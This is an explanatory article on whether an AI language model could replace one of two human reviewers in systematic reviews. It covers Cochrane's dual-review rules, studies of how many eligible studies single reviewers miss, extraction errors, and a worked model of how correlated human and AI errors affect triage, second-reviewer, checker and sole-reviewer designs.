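# Whether AI should replace one of two human reviewers in evidence synthesis

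## Why do systematic reviews use two people, and what would AI replace?

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question, using a method its authors fix in advance. Clinical guidelines, which advise doctors and health services on what treatment to offer, are based on such reviews. Cochrane, an international non-profit network, produced dozens of the reviews behind the World Health Organization's guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria and its lists of essential medicines and diagnostics, according to *Chapter I* of Cochrane's methods manual, the Cochrane Handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

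By convention, two people separately carry out the steps of a systematic review where mistakes are most likely, then compare their work. This roughly doubles the labour of those steps, and a review often takes more than two years to finish after its plan is published. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now compare an abstract with a list of criteria or extract a number from an article, so review teams have reason to ask whether an AI could replace one of the two people. The answer depends on what the second person contributes and which job the AI is given.

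### From a question to a guideline

Cochrane reviewers have determined whether giving corticosteroids to women at risk of premature birth helps their babies. To answer such a question, a team first writes a protocol, a plan that fixes the question, the methods and the eligibility criteria. These criteria specify which patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and kinds of study to include. The team then searches several databases and removes duplicates. This may leave thousands of records, each with a title and usually an abstract.

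Screening, or deciding which of these records are eligible, has two stages. In the first, a reviewer reads only the title and abstract and marks the record "yes", "no" or "maybe", the three options in Imperial College London's *Title and abstract screening*. The reviewer would exclude a trial that gave steroids to newborns instead of their mothers at this stage. In the second, the team obtains the full article for each remaining record and checks it against all the criteria. A trial that looked suitable in its abstract might turn out to have had no comparison group.

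The next step is data extraction, which means recording each included study's design, participants and results in a structured form. For the steroid question, the form would have fields for the number of babies in each group and the number who died. The work involves more than transcription. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) point out in *Chapter 5* of the Handbook that one study may appear in several contradictory reports, and that extractors must often calculate a missing figure, such as a standard deviation, from other statistics in the article.

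The reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct could have distorted its result. *Chapter 8*, by Higgins, Savović and colleagues, describes the tool Cochrane recommends for randomized trials. The tool divides the judgment into fixed domains, such as missing outcome data, each with a series of "signalling questions". The assessor answers these for one result at a time, since a trial may have measured deaths well and another outcome badly.

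Two people usually work on each of these four steps. The team then combines the results, often in a meta-analysis (a weighted average across studies), and rates how certain the combined evidence is. A guideline panel can then weigh the findings and write its recommendation. By then, nobody is likely to go back to the original articles. Li and colleagues warn that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely notice extraction errors.

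### What the second person is for

In dual independent review, two reviewers do the same task without seeing each other's decisions. They then compare their decisions by hand or with software that flags every mismatch. During adjudication, they discuss each difference, and a third person decides if they cannot agree. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends an experienced senior reviewer for this role, in guidance reproduced in Queen's University Library's *Systematic Reviews & Other Syntheses*. If a dispute over extracted data remains unresolved, Li and colleagues advise asking the original study's authors, and reporting the disagreement in the review if that does not settle it.

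Most disagreements over data occur because one extractor made a mistake, which both recognize as soon as they look. Catching these mistakes is the most obvious reason to have a second person, and it is also why the two work separately. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's completed form sees the colleague's answers before forming their own. Li and colleagues cite one study that found fewer errors when two people extracted data independently than when one extracted and another verified, but they describe the evidence for duplicate extraction as indirect.

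Disagreement can also reveal a fault in the instructions. Suppose one reviewer counts women with a planned early caesarean as "at risk of giving birth prematurely" and the other does not. They will keep disagreeing about trials that include these women until somebody rewrites the criterion. A person working alone would apply one reading throughout and never learn that the criterion could be read another way. Li and colleagues treat frequent disagreement on an item in the first few studies as a sign that the instructions may need changing.

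A second reviewer also helps guard against one reader's bias. Inclusion decisions involve judgment even under precise criteria, and the US agency notes that personal knowledge of the clinical area can sway them. An obstetrician, for example, may already know a trial, its authors and the dispute it caused. Li and colleagues prefer to pair reviewers from complementary disciplines, such as a topic specialist and a specialist in review methods, so that their preconceptions differ.

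An AI second reviewer could be good at catching slips but do little about vague criteria, particularly if the reviewer it is meant to check also wrote its instructions. Most accuracy figures are evidence only of how well an AI catches slips.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the search for the steroid review returned 1,000 records, 20 of which are truly eligible, and one reviewer screened them all with the following result.

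| | Reviewer keeps | Reviewer discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ineligible | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of eligible studies that the reviewer keeps, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the reviewer discards, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Librarians sometimes use "specificity" to mean the share of retrieved records that are relevant, which is more commonly called precision. The two eligible studies in the "discards" column are false exclusions, and the 49 ineligible records in the "keeps" column are false inclusions.

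Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor measure of screening. This reviewer scores 94.9%, but someone who excluded every record without reading it would score 98%, with a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity is also imprecise when few studies are eligible. With 20 eligible studies, each one missed lowers sensitivity by five percentage points, so a test on a single review cannot distinguish a good screener from a very good one.

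All these figures also depend on a reference standard, the set of decisions taken as correct. This is usually the list of studies that a human team finally included. If both members of that team missed a trial, an AI that found it would be marked wrong.

A false exclusion is more serious than a false inclusion because later screening does not correct it. The 49 ineligible records go on to full-text screening, where somebody spends some hours reading the articles and removes them, but nobody looks again at the two eligible trials. Readers of the finished review could not spot the loss either. The reporting standard in Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires reasons for excluding studies that readers might expect to find in the review, but only a count of exclusions at the title and abstract stage. If the missing trials were the ones in which steroids did not work,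 the review would overstate the benefit.

### What the rules require

Cochrane's screening rules are looser for the first pass over titles and abstracts, where mistakes are hardest to see, probably because that stage has by far the most records. Its standard C39 requires at least two people, working independently, to decide whether each study is eligible, but for the first pass a second person is "desirable, but not mandatory". The Handbook has allowed a single first screener since at least 2019. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Strawbridge, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Handbook's wording that one person is "acceptable" for the initial screen, while two are "essential" for the full text.

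The Handbook makes it mandatory for two people to independently extract outcome data, which feed directly into the conclusions, and highly desirable for two people to do the same for study characteristics. Cochrane also requires two people to apply the risk-of-bias tool. *Chapter 1* of the Handbook (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) defines "mandatory" to mean that a team must justify any departure from the standard, and that Cochrane may refuse to publish the review. Cochrane will not publish a review done by only one person.

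Other organisations' guidance differs. JBI, which also sets methods for systematic reviews, calls for two or more reviewers at both screening stages (*4.2.6 Selection of studies*). Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council advises that more than one author make the final selection of studies for a review or guideline (*Selecting studies and data extraction*).

Rapid reviews shorten some steps to meet a deadline, and the second person is often one of the first things they cut. *Paper 2: Performing rapid reviews*, a 2022 guide, reports that up to 40% of them use a single researcher at each stage of screening. Cochrane's own rapid reviews keep more of the double work. The table compares the rules for full Cochrane reviews with the recommendations in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024).

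| Step | Full Cochrane review | Cochrane rapid review |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract screening | Two people desirable, one allowed | Two people for at least 20% of records, then one if agreement is high |
| Full-text screening | Two people, mandatory | Same as for titles and abstracts |
| Extracting outcome data | Two people, mandatory | One extracts, a second verifies the key data |
| Judging risk of bias | Two people, mandatory | One judges, a second verifies |

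High agreement here means a kappa of about 0.8 or more. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high in screening. Two people who each kept a random 5% of records would still agree on about 90% of them. Garritty and colleagues acknowledge that the 20% sample is based on experience, not evidence. In the steroid example, it would be 200 records containing about four eligible trials, which is weak evidence for trusting one person to find the other sixteen.

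Strawbridge and colleagues object to partial double screening altogether. They calculate that if two people screen half of 1,000 records and agree on 90%, a lone screener could discard up to 50 records from the other half that deserved a full reading. The actual number would be lower, because some of those 50 disagreements would concern records the lone screener had kept. If there were only 20 eligible trials, most of the 50 could not be eligible anyway. But Garritty and colleagues also advise against using one screener throughout, because studies comparing the two methods found that single screening misses more. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports that estimate from a randomized trial.

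These differences change what "replacing a reviewer" means. If only one person would have screened the abstracts for a Cochrane review, an AI working alongside them adds a reader. But when reviewers screen full texts or extract outcome data, the AI would replace a person the rules now require.

### What an AI would do in a review

To screen with a language model, a reviewer writes the eligibility criteria into an instruction and adds a record's title and abstract, or the full article. The model returns "include" or "exclude", with a reason if the reviewer asks for one. Software repeats this for each record. For extraction, the model receives the article and a list of fields and returns values, such as the number of women in each group, sometimes with the passage each value came from. Because the model was trained on a large body of general text, it needs no examples from the review itself.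 However, its output depends on how the criteria are worded, and it can give a confident answer when the article doesn't contain one.

Older screening tools depend on the reviewers' own decisions. Swab (2026) simulated ten completed reviews in one of these tools, a free program called ASReview, starting each run with one relevant and one irrelevant record. The program uses the words in those two records to estimate how likely each remaining record is to be relevant, and moves the likeliest to the top. A person judges the next record, the program recalculates, and the process repeats. In a review of the safety of a class of diabetes drugs, a person following this order would have found 95% of the 105 relevant articles after reading about 225 of 771 records. This kind of classifier is useful for ordering records, but it is hard to treat as an independent second opinion because it needs people's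 decisions to work and learns from the mistaken ones as well as the correct ones. A language model can assess the first record without any earlier decisions.

Extraction has changed even more. When Li and colleagues' chapter was last updated, in October 2019, most automated tools only highlighted sentences that might contain the data reviewers wanted, and none handled more than seven items. Li and colleagues suggested that automation might serve as a check on manual extraction before it could replace it.

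Replacing one of the two human reviewers with AI is one of four designs now under discussion, which differ in the human work they remove. In triage, AI ranks or discards records before people look at them. Ranking alone replaces neither reviewer, but if the AI discards a record, neither reviewer reads it. With AI as second independent reviewer, the AI and one person judge every record separately, and a person resolves their disagreements. With AI as checker, a person decides first and the AI looks for mistakes in those decisions. With AI as sole reviewer, the AI does the task and no person repeats or checks each decision. A team could use different approaches for different steps, such as triage for abstracts, two people for full texts, and AI as second reviewer for data extraction.

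## How many errors does the second human catch?

The most direct evidence on abstracts comes from a randomized trial that Gartlehner and colleagues published in 2020, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They ran it on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers help classify research. Each of the 280 participants received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic, completed a training exercise, and then marked each abstract as relevant or irrelevant using preset criteria. Together they made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. Gartlehner and colleagues scored these decisions against two published systematic reviews.

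One reviewer alone had a sensitivity of 86.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 80.6% to 91.2%. Two reviewers together had a sensitivity of 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%), so the second reviewer caught about four in five of the eligible studies that the first would have missed. Specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, as expected if a record is included whenever either reviewer keeps it.

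Volunteers were randomly assigned to topics, not to single or paired screening. Everyone screened alone, and the figures for two reviewers come from combining their decisions afterwards. This is a fair way to measure how often two people overlook the same study, but it leaves out adjudication, in which a pair might agree to exclude a study that one of them had correctly included.

The estimate of sensitivity also depends on far fewer decisions than the headline number, because most of the abstracts were ineligible. *Risk factors for abstracts falsely excluded during single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2023) later reanalysed the 1,000 decisions about eligible abstracts, which covered 80 references from just two reviews.

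### Would experts do better than volunteers?

In an earlier analysis of the trial, which has slightly different figures, 74% of the volunteers rated their screening experience as good or very good (Gartlehner and Affengruber, 2020, *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening*). Neither experience nor knowledge of the subject had a statistically significant effect on whether volunteers decided correctly.

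But people rated their own experience, and a review team has other advantages. Its members usually help write the criteria, test them on a sample of records and discuss the awkward cases before they start, while a volunteer gets a short exercise. Two other projects suggest that this preparation and the difficulty of the topic both matter. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, the crowd as a whole missed only 4 of 109 included studies. In the review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, the crowd missed 14 of 123, which the reviewers blamed on a complicated definition of who counted as a participant and a training module with only five practice records.

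The 13% figure is therefore probably too high for an experienced reviewer working on their own team's question. Studies of professional reviewers mostly report lower figures, though these vary widely.

### What professional reviewers miss

*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) collected four earlier evaluations in which nine reviewers, each working alone, carried out 23 screenings of titles and abstracts. The median screening missed 5% of eligible studies, several missed none, and the worst missed 58%. In total, the reviewers missed 53 of 733 eligible studies (7%), counting a study once for each person who screened it.

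The six experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% of eligible studies, and the three less experienced ones missed 13%. The 58% came from one of those three, who missed 11 of 19 eligible studies in a review of pigs and pork as a source of hepatitis E. This reviewer had a master's degree in public health and more than two years of screening experience. Without them, the less experienced group's median would still be 9%, but based on only two people. One experienced reviewer's results also varied widely, from 3% of eligible studies missed in one set of records to 21% in another.

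A later study from the same group, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite pattern in 33 single screenings at Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The most experienced screeners wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies per person as those with average experience. Nobody investigated why, and the experienced screeners may have had harder searches. Still, a team can't assume that a senior reviewer can safely screen alone.

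These studies provide little evidence on full-text screening, where Cochrane requires a second person. Stoll, Izadi and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of a Second Reviewer for Study Selection in Systematic Reviews*, measured reviewers' errors at both the abstract and full-text stages of one large review of behavioural treatments for chronic illness. Two experienced reviewers independently screened 15,000 records, then the full texts of the 507 they kept, and included 242 reports. Of these, one reviewer had wrongly excluded 22 (9.1%) at the abstract stage and the other 16 (6.6%). At the full-text stage, they wrongly excluded 29 (11.9%) and 16 (6.6%).

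These reviewers were no more reliable when they had the whole article in front of them. Mistakes also accumulate over the two stages. Based on the counts, one of these reviewers working alone through both would have missed roughly 14% to 17% of the final list on average, depending on how often the same person made the same mistake twice.

For the next 15,000 records, only one reviewer read each abstract, though both still read the full texts. This produced 226 included reports, 16 fewer than before. That is about the loss we would expect from the first batch's results, but a gap of that size between two random samples could easily be due to chance. Stoll and colleagues base their case for double screening on the number of reports that one reviewer wrongly excluded and a colleague restored, which was 66 in the first batch and 22 in the second. This comparison was bound to favour double screening,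 because when only one person read each abstract, nobody else could catch mistakes at that stage.

### An error rate that mixes two kinds of error

The largest dataset gives an error rate of 10.76%, or about one abstract in nine, but this figure is easy to misread. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews that a US research centre completed between 2010 and 2017, covering 139,467 citations and 85 reviewers (86 according to the article's abstract). It counted a reviewer's decision on an abstract as an error if it differed from the final list of included studies. The error rate varied from 5.76% to 21.11% between clinical areas.

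The 10.76% error rate combines false exclusions with false inclusions, so it is not the share of eligible studies that reviewers missed. Only 5.48% of the citations were eligible in the end, and at least one of the two reviewers had kept each of them. False exclusions therefore can't have been much more than 2.7% of all decisions, so at least three-quarters of the errors must have been false inclusions. Many of those were presumably sensible requests to see the full article. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some errors were unavoidable because the abstract did not contain enough information.

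They nevertheless suggest that a tool with an error rate similar to a human's might be adequate and could serve as one of the two reviewers. But the error rate has the same flaw as overall accuracy, since a tool that excluded every citation would have an error rate of 5.48%, lower than that of the human reviewers.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Who screened | Eligible studies one person missed | Reference standard |
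|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 280 volunteers | 13% of abstracts | Two reviews by other people |
| Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) | 9 reviewers | Median 5% of abstracts (0% to 58%) | Mostly lists agreed by two screeners |
| Stoll and colleagues | 2 experienced reviewers | 7% and 9% of abstracts; 7% and 12% of full texts | The pair's own agreed list |
| Wang and colleagues | 85 reviewers | Not reported separately | The teams' own final lists |

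Much of the difference comes from the reference standard. If the correct answers are whatever a pair of reviewers finally agreed on, a relevant study that both of them excluded isn't counted as an error. Stoll and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used this method and acknowledge the problem. It makes a single reviewer look more accurate than they are, and it cannot measure how many studies both reviewers miss. Gartlehner and colleagues could measure this because they took their correct answers from reviews that other people had already finished.

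Reviewers can also find joint misses by checking the reference lists of included studies. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes an orthopaedic review whose team did this. Two screeners had excluded 11 of the 134 eligible publications (8%) after the original search found them, compared with about 3% in the crowd trial. This is a single review, and Affengruber and colleagues judged the study to be at high risk of bias, but it suggests that two people can miss more eligible studies than the trial implies.

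The review question also affects how many studies a single reviewer misses. In the crowd trial's earlier analysis, single reviewers missed 16% of eligible studies on the public health topic and 9% on the drug topic. The drug topic included only randomized trials, while the public health topic also included other designs, so screeners had more to recognize. In their 2019 review, Waffenschmidt and colleagues similarly note that vague questions leave more to the reader's interpretation. Among three reviews screened by the same two people, the one with the narrowest question gave the best results.

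### Which studies people miss

Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening*, looked for features that made eligible studies more likely to be wrongly excluded. They had 924 decisions on 73 studies, apparently from the same crowd trial. Reviewers wrongly excluded studies 18.4% of the time when the abstract gave too little information about the study, compared with 6.0% when the information was sufficient. The confidence intervals (14.6% to 22.8%, and 4.4% to 8.3%) do not overlap. An unclear study design had a smaller effect, with false exclusion rates of 15.4% when the design was unclear and 9.4% when it was clear.

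Reviewers missed 9.3% of randomized trials in Affengruber and colleagues' data, even though the titles of these trials usually state the study design. In the 2023 analysis, cross-sectional studies (which survey people at one point in time), controlled before-and-after studies and articles in lower-ranked journals were more likely to be missed. The reviewer's experience, expertise and native language were among the least useful predictors.

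Much of the error comes from the abstract, which both reviewers read. The 11 publications missed in the orthopaedic review had uninformative titles and abstracts, which is presumably why they got past two people. A shared language barrier can have the same effect. Affengruber and colleagues' 2022 review also describes a fibromyalgia review in which pairs of English-speaking reviewers judged the full texts of articles in other languages and wrongly excluded 6 of 53 eligible studies. A second person with the same limitation is a weak safeguard against such mistakes, and whether an AI would be a better one depends on how much its mistakes overlap with a person's.

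### What the missing studies did to the findings

A missed study matters most if it changes a review's findings. Two of the evaluations in Waffenschmidt and colleagues' 2019 review tested this by repeating the meta-analysis without the studies that a single reviewer had missed. The findings would have changed substantially in three of the seven screenings tested, and the effect was negligible or nil in the other four.

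Three of the seven single screenings would have led to a different answer, but the same less experienced reviewer did all three, including the one that missed 11 of 19 studies. Experienced reviewers did the other four. These results show that one poor screener can spoil a review, but they don't justify saying that 43% of singly screened reviews would reach a different answer.

The German assessments are more reassuring. In the 33 single screenings, people missed 29 studies, but the institute's other searches, such as those of reference lists and trial registries, would have found 24 of them. Omitting the remaining five did not change the conclusion of any assessment. Waffenschmidt and colleagues point out that these other searches also take time, and that readers may distrust an assessment with obvious gaps even if its conclusion holds.

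However, the searches were small, averaging eight relevant studies each, and the test was lenient, because a result could change a fair amount without reversing the overall conclusion about a treatment. Guideline panels also use the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence, so the missing studies may still have mattered to them even when the conclusion stayed the same.

### Errors in extracted data

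Extraction errors are more common than screening errors, but researchers have studied them less. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies of them. In one, a statistician checked reviews from a Cochrane group and found errors in half of them. All the errors altered the summary results, though according to the study none affected a review's conclusions. Another study compared extractors with minimal, moderate and substantial experience, and the median error rate was between 24% and 28% in every group.

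*Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, a 2006 pilot study by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, is the usual source for the benefit of double extraction. Its "single" extraction involved two people, one who extracted the data and one who verified them. Its "double" extraction was the usual kind, in which two people extract the data independently. Four reviewers applied both methods to 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders.

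Verified single extraction produced more errors than double extraction (a relative difference of 21.7%), but double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Mathes and colleagues report that the combined results of the six meta-analyses barely differed. The study therefore measures the benefit of having the second person extract data independently instead of checking a completed form. It cannot show how one person with no checker would have done, and four reviewers are too few to settle even the comparison it did make.

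A newer trial comes closer to measuring the benefit of a second person. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to extract data on harmful side effects from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments. Participants then cross-checked their work. After the check, the share of trials with extraction errors fell from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for the others.

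The check thus removed every error from about a third of the trials with extraction errors and left at least one in each of the rest. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a preprint of the study, reports that all the participants were postgraduate students. Professional extractors may do better, although the earlier finding on experience gives little reason to expect it. The study also compared the same people's work before and after checking. Tang and colleagues randomized the order of the topics, not whether people had a partner. They suggest that review teams consider a third extractor, which would be an argument for adding an AI to the pair before using it to replace one of them.

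Hamilton and colleagues repeated the searches, full-text screening, data extraction and meta-analysis of published reviews and frequently got different results, but the discrepancies rarely changed the combined estimates meaningfully.

### What the second person adds at each step

In the steroid example, the search returned 1,000 records, of which 20 were eligible. At the crowd trial's rates, one person screening the abstracts would miss between two and three of the 20 trials, and two people would miss one at most. The second person would catch about two trials that the first missed, but would also send about 100 more ineligible articles to full-text screening. If the first screener were as good as the typical experienced reviewer in Waffenschmidt and colleagues' 2019 review, who missed 3%, the second would usually have at most one trial to catch.

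Much of this second reading is wasted on clearly ineligible records. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* describes how to reduce it by accepting one reviewer's exclusion when the record fails several criteria or a relatively objective one. This approach kept 98% to 100% of eligible studies across many reviews. The second reviewer is most useful for doubtful records, particularly those with poor abstracts.

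Stoll and colleagues' figures suggest that at the full-text stage, the second reviewer would keep one or two of the 20 trials from being wrongly excluded. That is about as many as at the abstract stage, with far fewer documents to read, though each takes longer.

At Tang and colleagues' error rates, one person extracting data would make mistakes in 12 or 13 of the 20 trials. A second person's check would reduce that to eight or nine. This is the largest reduction at any of the three steps, but extraction is also where two people leave the most errors.

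## What happens to errors when a person and an AI are combined?

When two reviewers screen the same records, an eligible study stays in the review if at least one of them includes it and nobody later overrules that decision. The number of eligible studies the pair loses depends on how often each reviewer wrongly excludes one, whether they miss the same studies, and how the team resolves their disagreements.

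Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. A person screening the titles and abstracts has a sensitivity of 87%, about the same as a single volunteer in the crowd trial, and a specificity of 95%. An AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. On average, the person alone would miss 13 eligible studies and keep 245 ineligible records, while the AI alone would miss 10 and keep 735.

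### The chance that both miss a study

If their errors are independent, the AI misses 10% of eligible studies whether or not the person kept them. It would therefore miss 10% of the person's 13, leaving 1.3 studies that neither found. But a poor abstract can mislead both, so the general formula has a second term:

P(both miss) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + ρ√[s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two reviewers' sensitivities, so 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂ are the shares of eligible studies that each one misses. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that both miss an eligible study is the product of these shares. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors on eligible studies. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the reviewers tend to miss the same studies, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

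The square root turns this correlation into a probability. A decision that is right with probability s has a standard deviation of √[s(1 − s)]. Multiplying the correlation by both standard deviations gives the covariance, which is how much more likely a joint miss is than it would be if the errors were independent. Medical statisticians use the same mathematics for patients who take two diagnostic tests, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains.

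In the example, the square root is 0.101. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.030 to the original 0.013, so the pair misses 4.3 studies instead of 1.3. The result would be roughly the same if both reviewers always missed the same four studies and their other errors were independent.

When two reviewers' errors are correlated, the second is less likely to catch the studies the first missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical testing, where the second of two positively dependent tests is less sensitive among people the first called negative. Here, the AI finds 90% of the 13 studies the person missed if errors are independent, but only 67% if the correlation is 0.3.

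When two people screen the same abstracts, their errors seem to be nearly independent. Two people who each find 86.6% of eligible studies would together find 98.2% if their errors were independent. Gartlehner and colleagues measured 97.5% in the crowd trial, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, but the confidence interval for the pair also allows a correlation above 0.25. The volunteers were also strangers, and colleagues who trained together might share more mistakes.

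### Keep if either does, or only if both do

The simplest way to combine two decisions is to keep a record if either reviewer keeps it, as in the reviews that Wang and colleagues studied. In the example, assuming independent errors, this rule sends 1,042 records forward, including 98.7 of the 100 eligible studies. Requiring both reviewers to keep a record sends only 115 forward, including 78.3 eligible studies, and so loses more eligible studies than either reviewer would alone.

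Two people with the same 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity would send 576 records forward under the "either" rule and miss 1.7 eligible studies. Replacing one of them with the AI therefore reduces the number of missed studies by less than 0.5 and adds about 465 ineligible records to those sent forward.

The "either" rule can become unworkable if one partner keeps too many papers. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid review that had to pick out studies done in the software industry from 445 papers. A person chose 33. Keeping every paper that either of two models chose would have left 228, because one model treated almost any claim of industrial relevance as a match. The team added a third model and required all three to agree, which left 43. Requiring agreement suited a review meant to show practitioners the most notable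 cases, but it would be risky for a review that needs every eligible study.

### What adjudication can lose

Teams can avoid reading so many extra articles by adjudicating disagreements. If their errors are independent, the person and the AI would disagree on about 927 records, compared with 488 for two such people. The AI alone would keep 710 of the 927, of which about 12 are eligible, and the person alone would keep the other 217, of which about nine are eligible. The adjudicator therefore has to find about 20 eligible studies among 927 records.

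Any of those 20 that the adjudicator wrongly rejects is also lost. Rejecting one in ten would raise the total loss from 1.3 studies to 3.3, and rejecting one in four would raise it to 6.4. Disputed abstracts are probably harder than average, so one in ten may be optimistic. Even so, the team would do worse than the person working alone only if the adjudicator rejected more than half of the 20.

Correlated errors also reduce the number of disagreements, which could mislead a team. If the correlation is 0.3 for both ineligible and eligible records, disagreements fall from 927 to about 690, while studies missed by both reviewers rise from 1.3 to 4.3. The team would see more agreement even though the reviewers were catching fewer of each other's mistakes. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review that used two models for screening and sent their disagreements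 to a person, accordingly treats agreement between models as a sign of consistency, not accuracy.

### The four designs, step by step

In triage, the AI reads all 5,000 records first and discards 4,175, including ten eligible studies. One person then reads the remaining 825 and, if errors are independent, misses another 11.7 of the 90 eligible studies left. The total loss is 21.7, as under the "both" rule, because a record must still pass both the AI and the person. A second person reading the same 825 records could recover most of the first person's misses but none of the AI's.

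A sensible team would therefore set a triage tool to keep more records than this AI does. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly the instructions favoured inclusion. When they strongly favoured it, the older model GPT-3.5 kept every eligible study in 23 Cochrane reviews but discarded only 42% of the ineligible records.

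When the AI is a second independent reviewer, it and the person each judge all 5,000 records, so a record is excluded without further review only if both reject it. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) illustrates how this differs from triage with a single model. As a filter before a human screener, the model would have left people only 13.6% of the ineligible records to read, but lost 8.8% of the eligible ones. If it had instead screened alongside someone who read every record, a person would have settled their disagreements.

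When the AI acts as a checker, the person first screens all 5,000 records and discards 4,668. The AI then reads the discarded records and flags about 710 that it would have kept, which the person reviews again. Because the AI checks only exclusions, it cannot remove the nine or so eligible studies that the person kept but it would have discarded. If the person wrongly dismisses one in ten of the correct flags, the review loses 2.5 eligible studies in total. This assumes that the AI judges each record without seeing the person's reasons. If it sees them, it might accept a plausible but mistaken reason, which would make its errors more correlated with the person's.

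If the AI is the sole reviewer, it reads all 5,000 records, sends 825 to the next stage and loses ten eligible studies. This loses fewer studies than triage followed by one person, because no person can wrongly reject any of the 90 eligible studies that the AI kept, but it sends far more ineligible articles to the next stage.

| Design | Abstracts people read | Eligible studies lost, ρ = 0 | Eligible studies lost, ρ = 0.3 |
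|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 5,000 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Triage, then one person | 825 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
| Second reviewer, keep if either does | 5,000 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Second reviewer, with adjudication | 5,000, then 927 again | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Checker of exclusions | 5,000, then 710 again | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Sole reviewer | None | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The adjudication and checker rows assume that people wrongly reject one in ten of the eligible studies they recheck. The counts of rechecked records assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. Correlated errors slightly help triage, because a person is more likely to keep a study that the AI has already kept, but they harm every design that relies on one reviewer to catch studies the other missed.

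### Why a weaker partner can be better

When the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the person's, an AI with 90% sensitivity leaves 4.3 eligible studies that both reviewers miss. If their errors were unrelated, an AI with 80% sensitivity would leave only 2.6, and one that missed a third of all eligible studies would leave about 4.3.

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze, 316 of which were eligible. The second run found 82.9% of the eligible records, but the two runs together found only 276. Gemini 3 found fewer by itself (77.2%), yet Gemini 3 and the first GPT-5.4 run together found 295. This mixed pair also kept more records for full-text screening, 820 compared with 548 for the two GPT-5.4 runs.

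Medical tests can also miss the same cases when repeated. Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that found nine of ten cancers. If errors were independent, repeating the test should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%, but the repeat missed the same patient. Ten patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows why checking twice with the same tool may add little.

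### Do different models make different mistakes?

Choosing a model from another company only partly avoids shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture, so a pair of better models may not be much safer.

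The ρ in the formula depends on how often two screeners are wrong about the same study, which this 60% doesn't measure. An eligible study has only one wrong answer, "exclude", so two screeners who are both wrong always agree. Kim and colleagues' test on job applications is closer to screening, because models rated how well a résumé fitted a job description. When two models came from different companies, their differences from the human ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, since each mistake would count as an error by both models.

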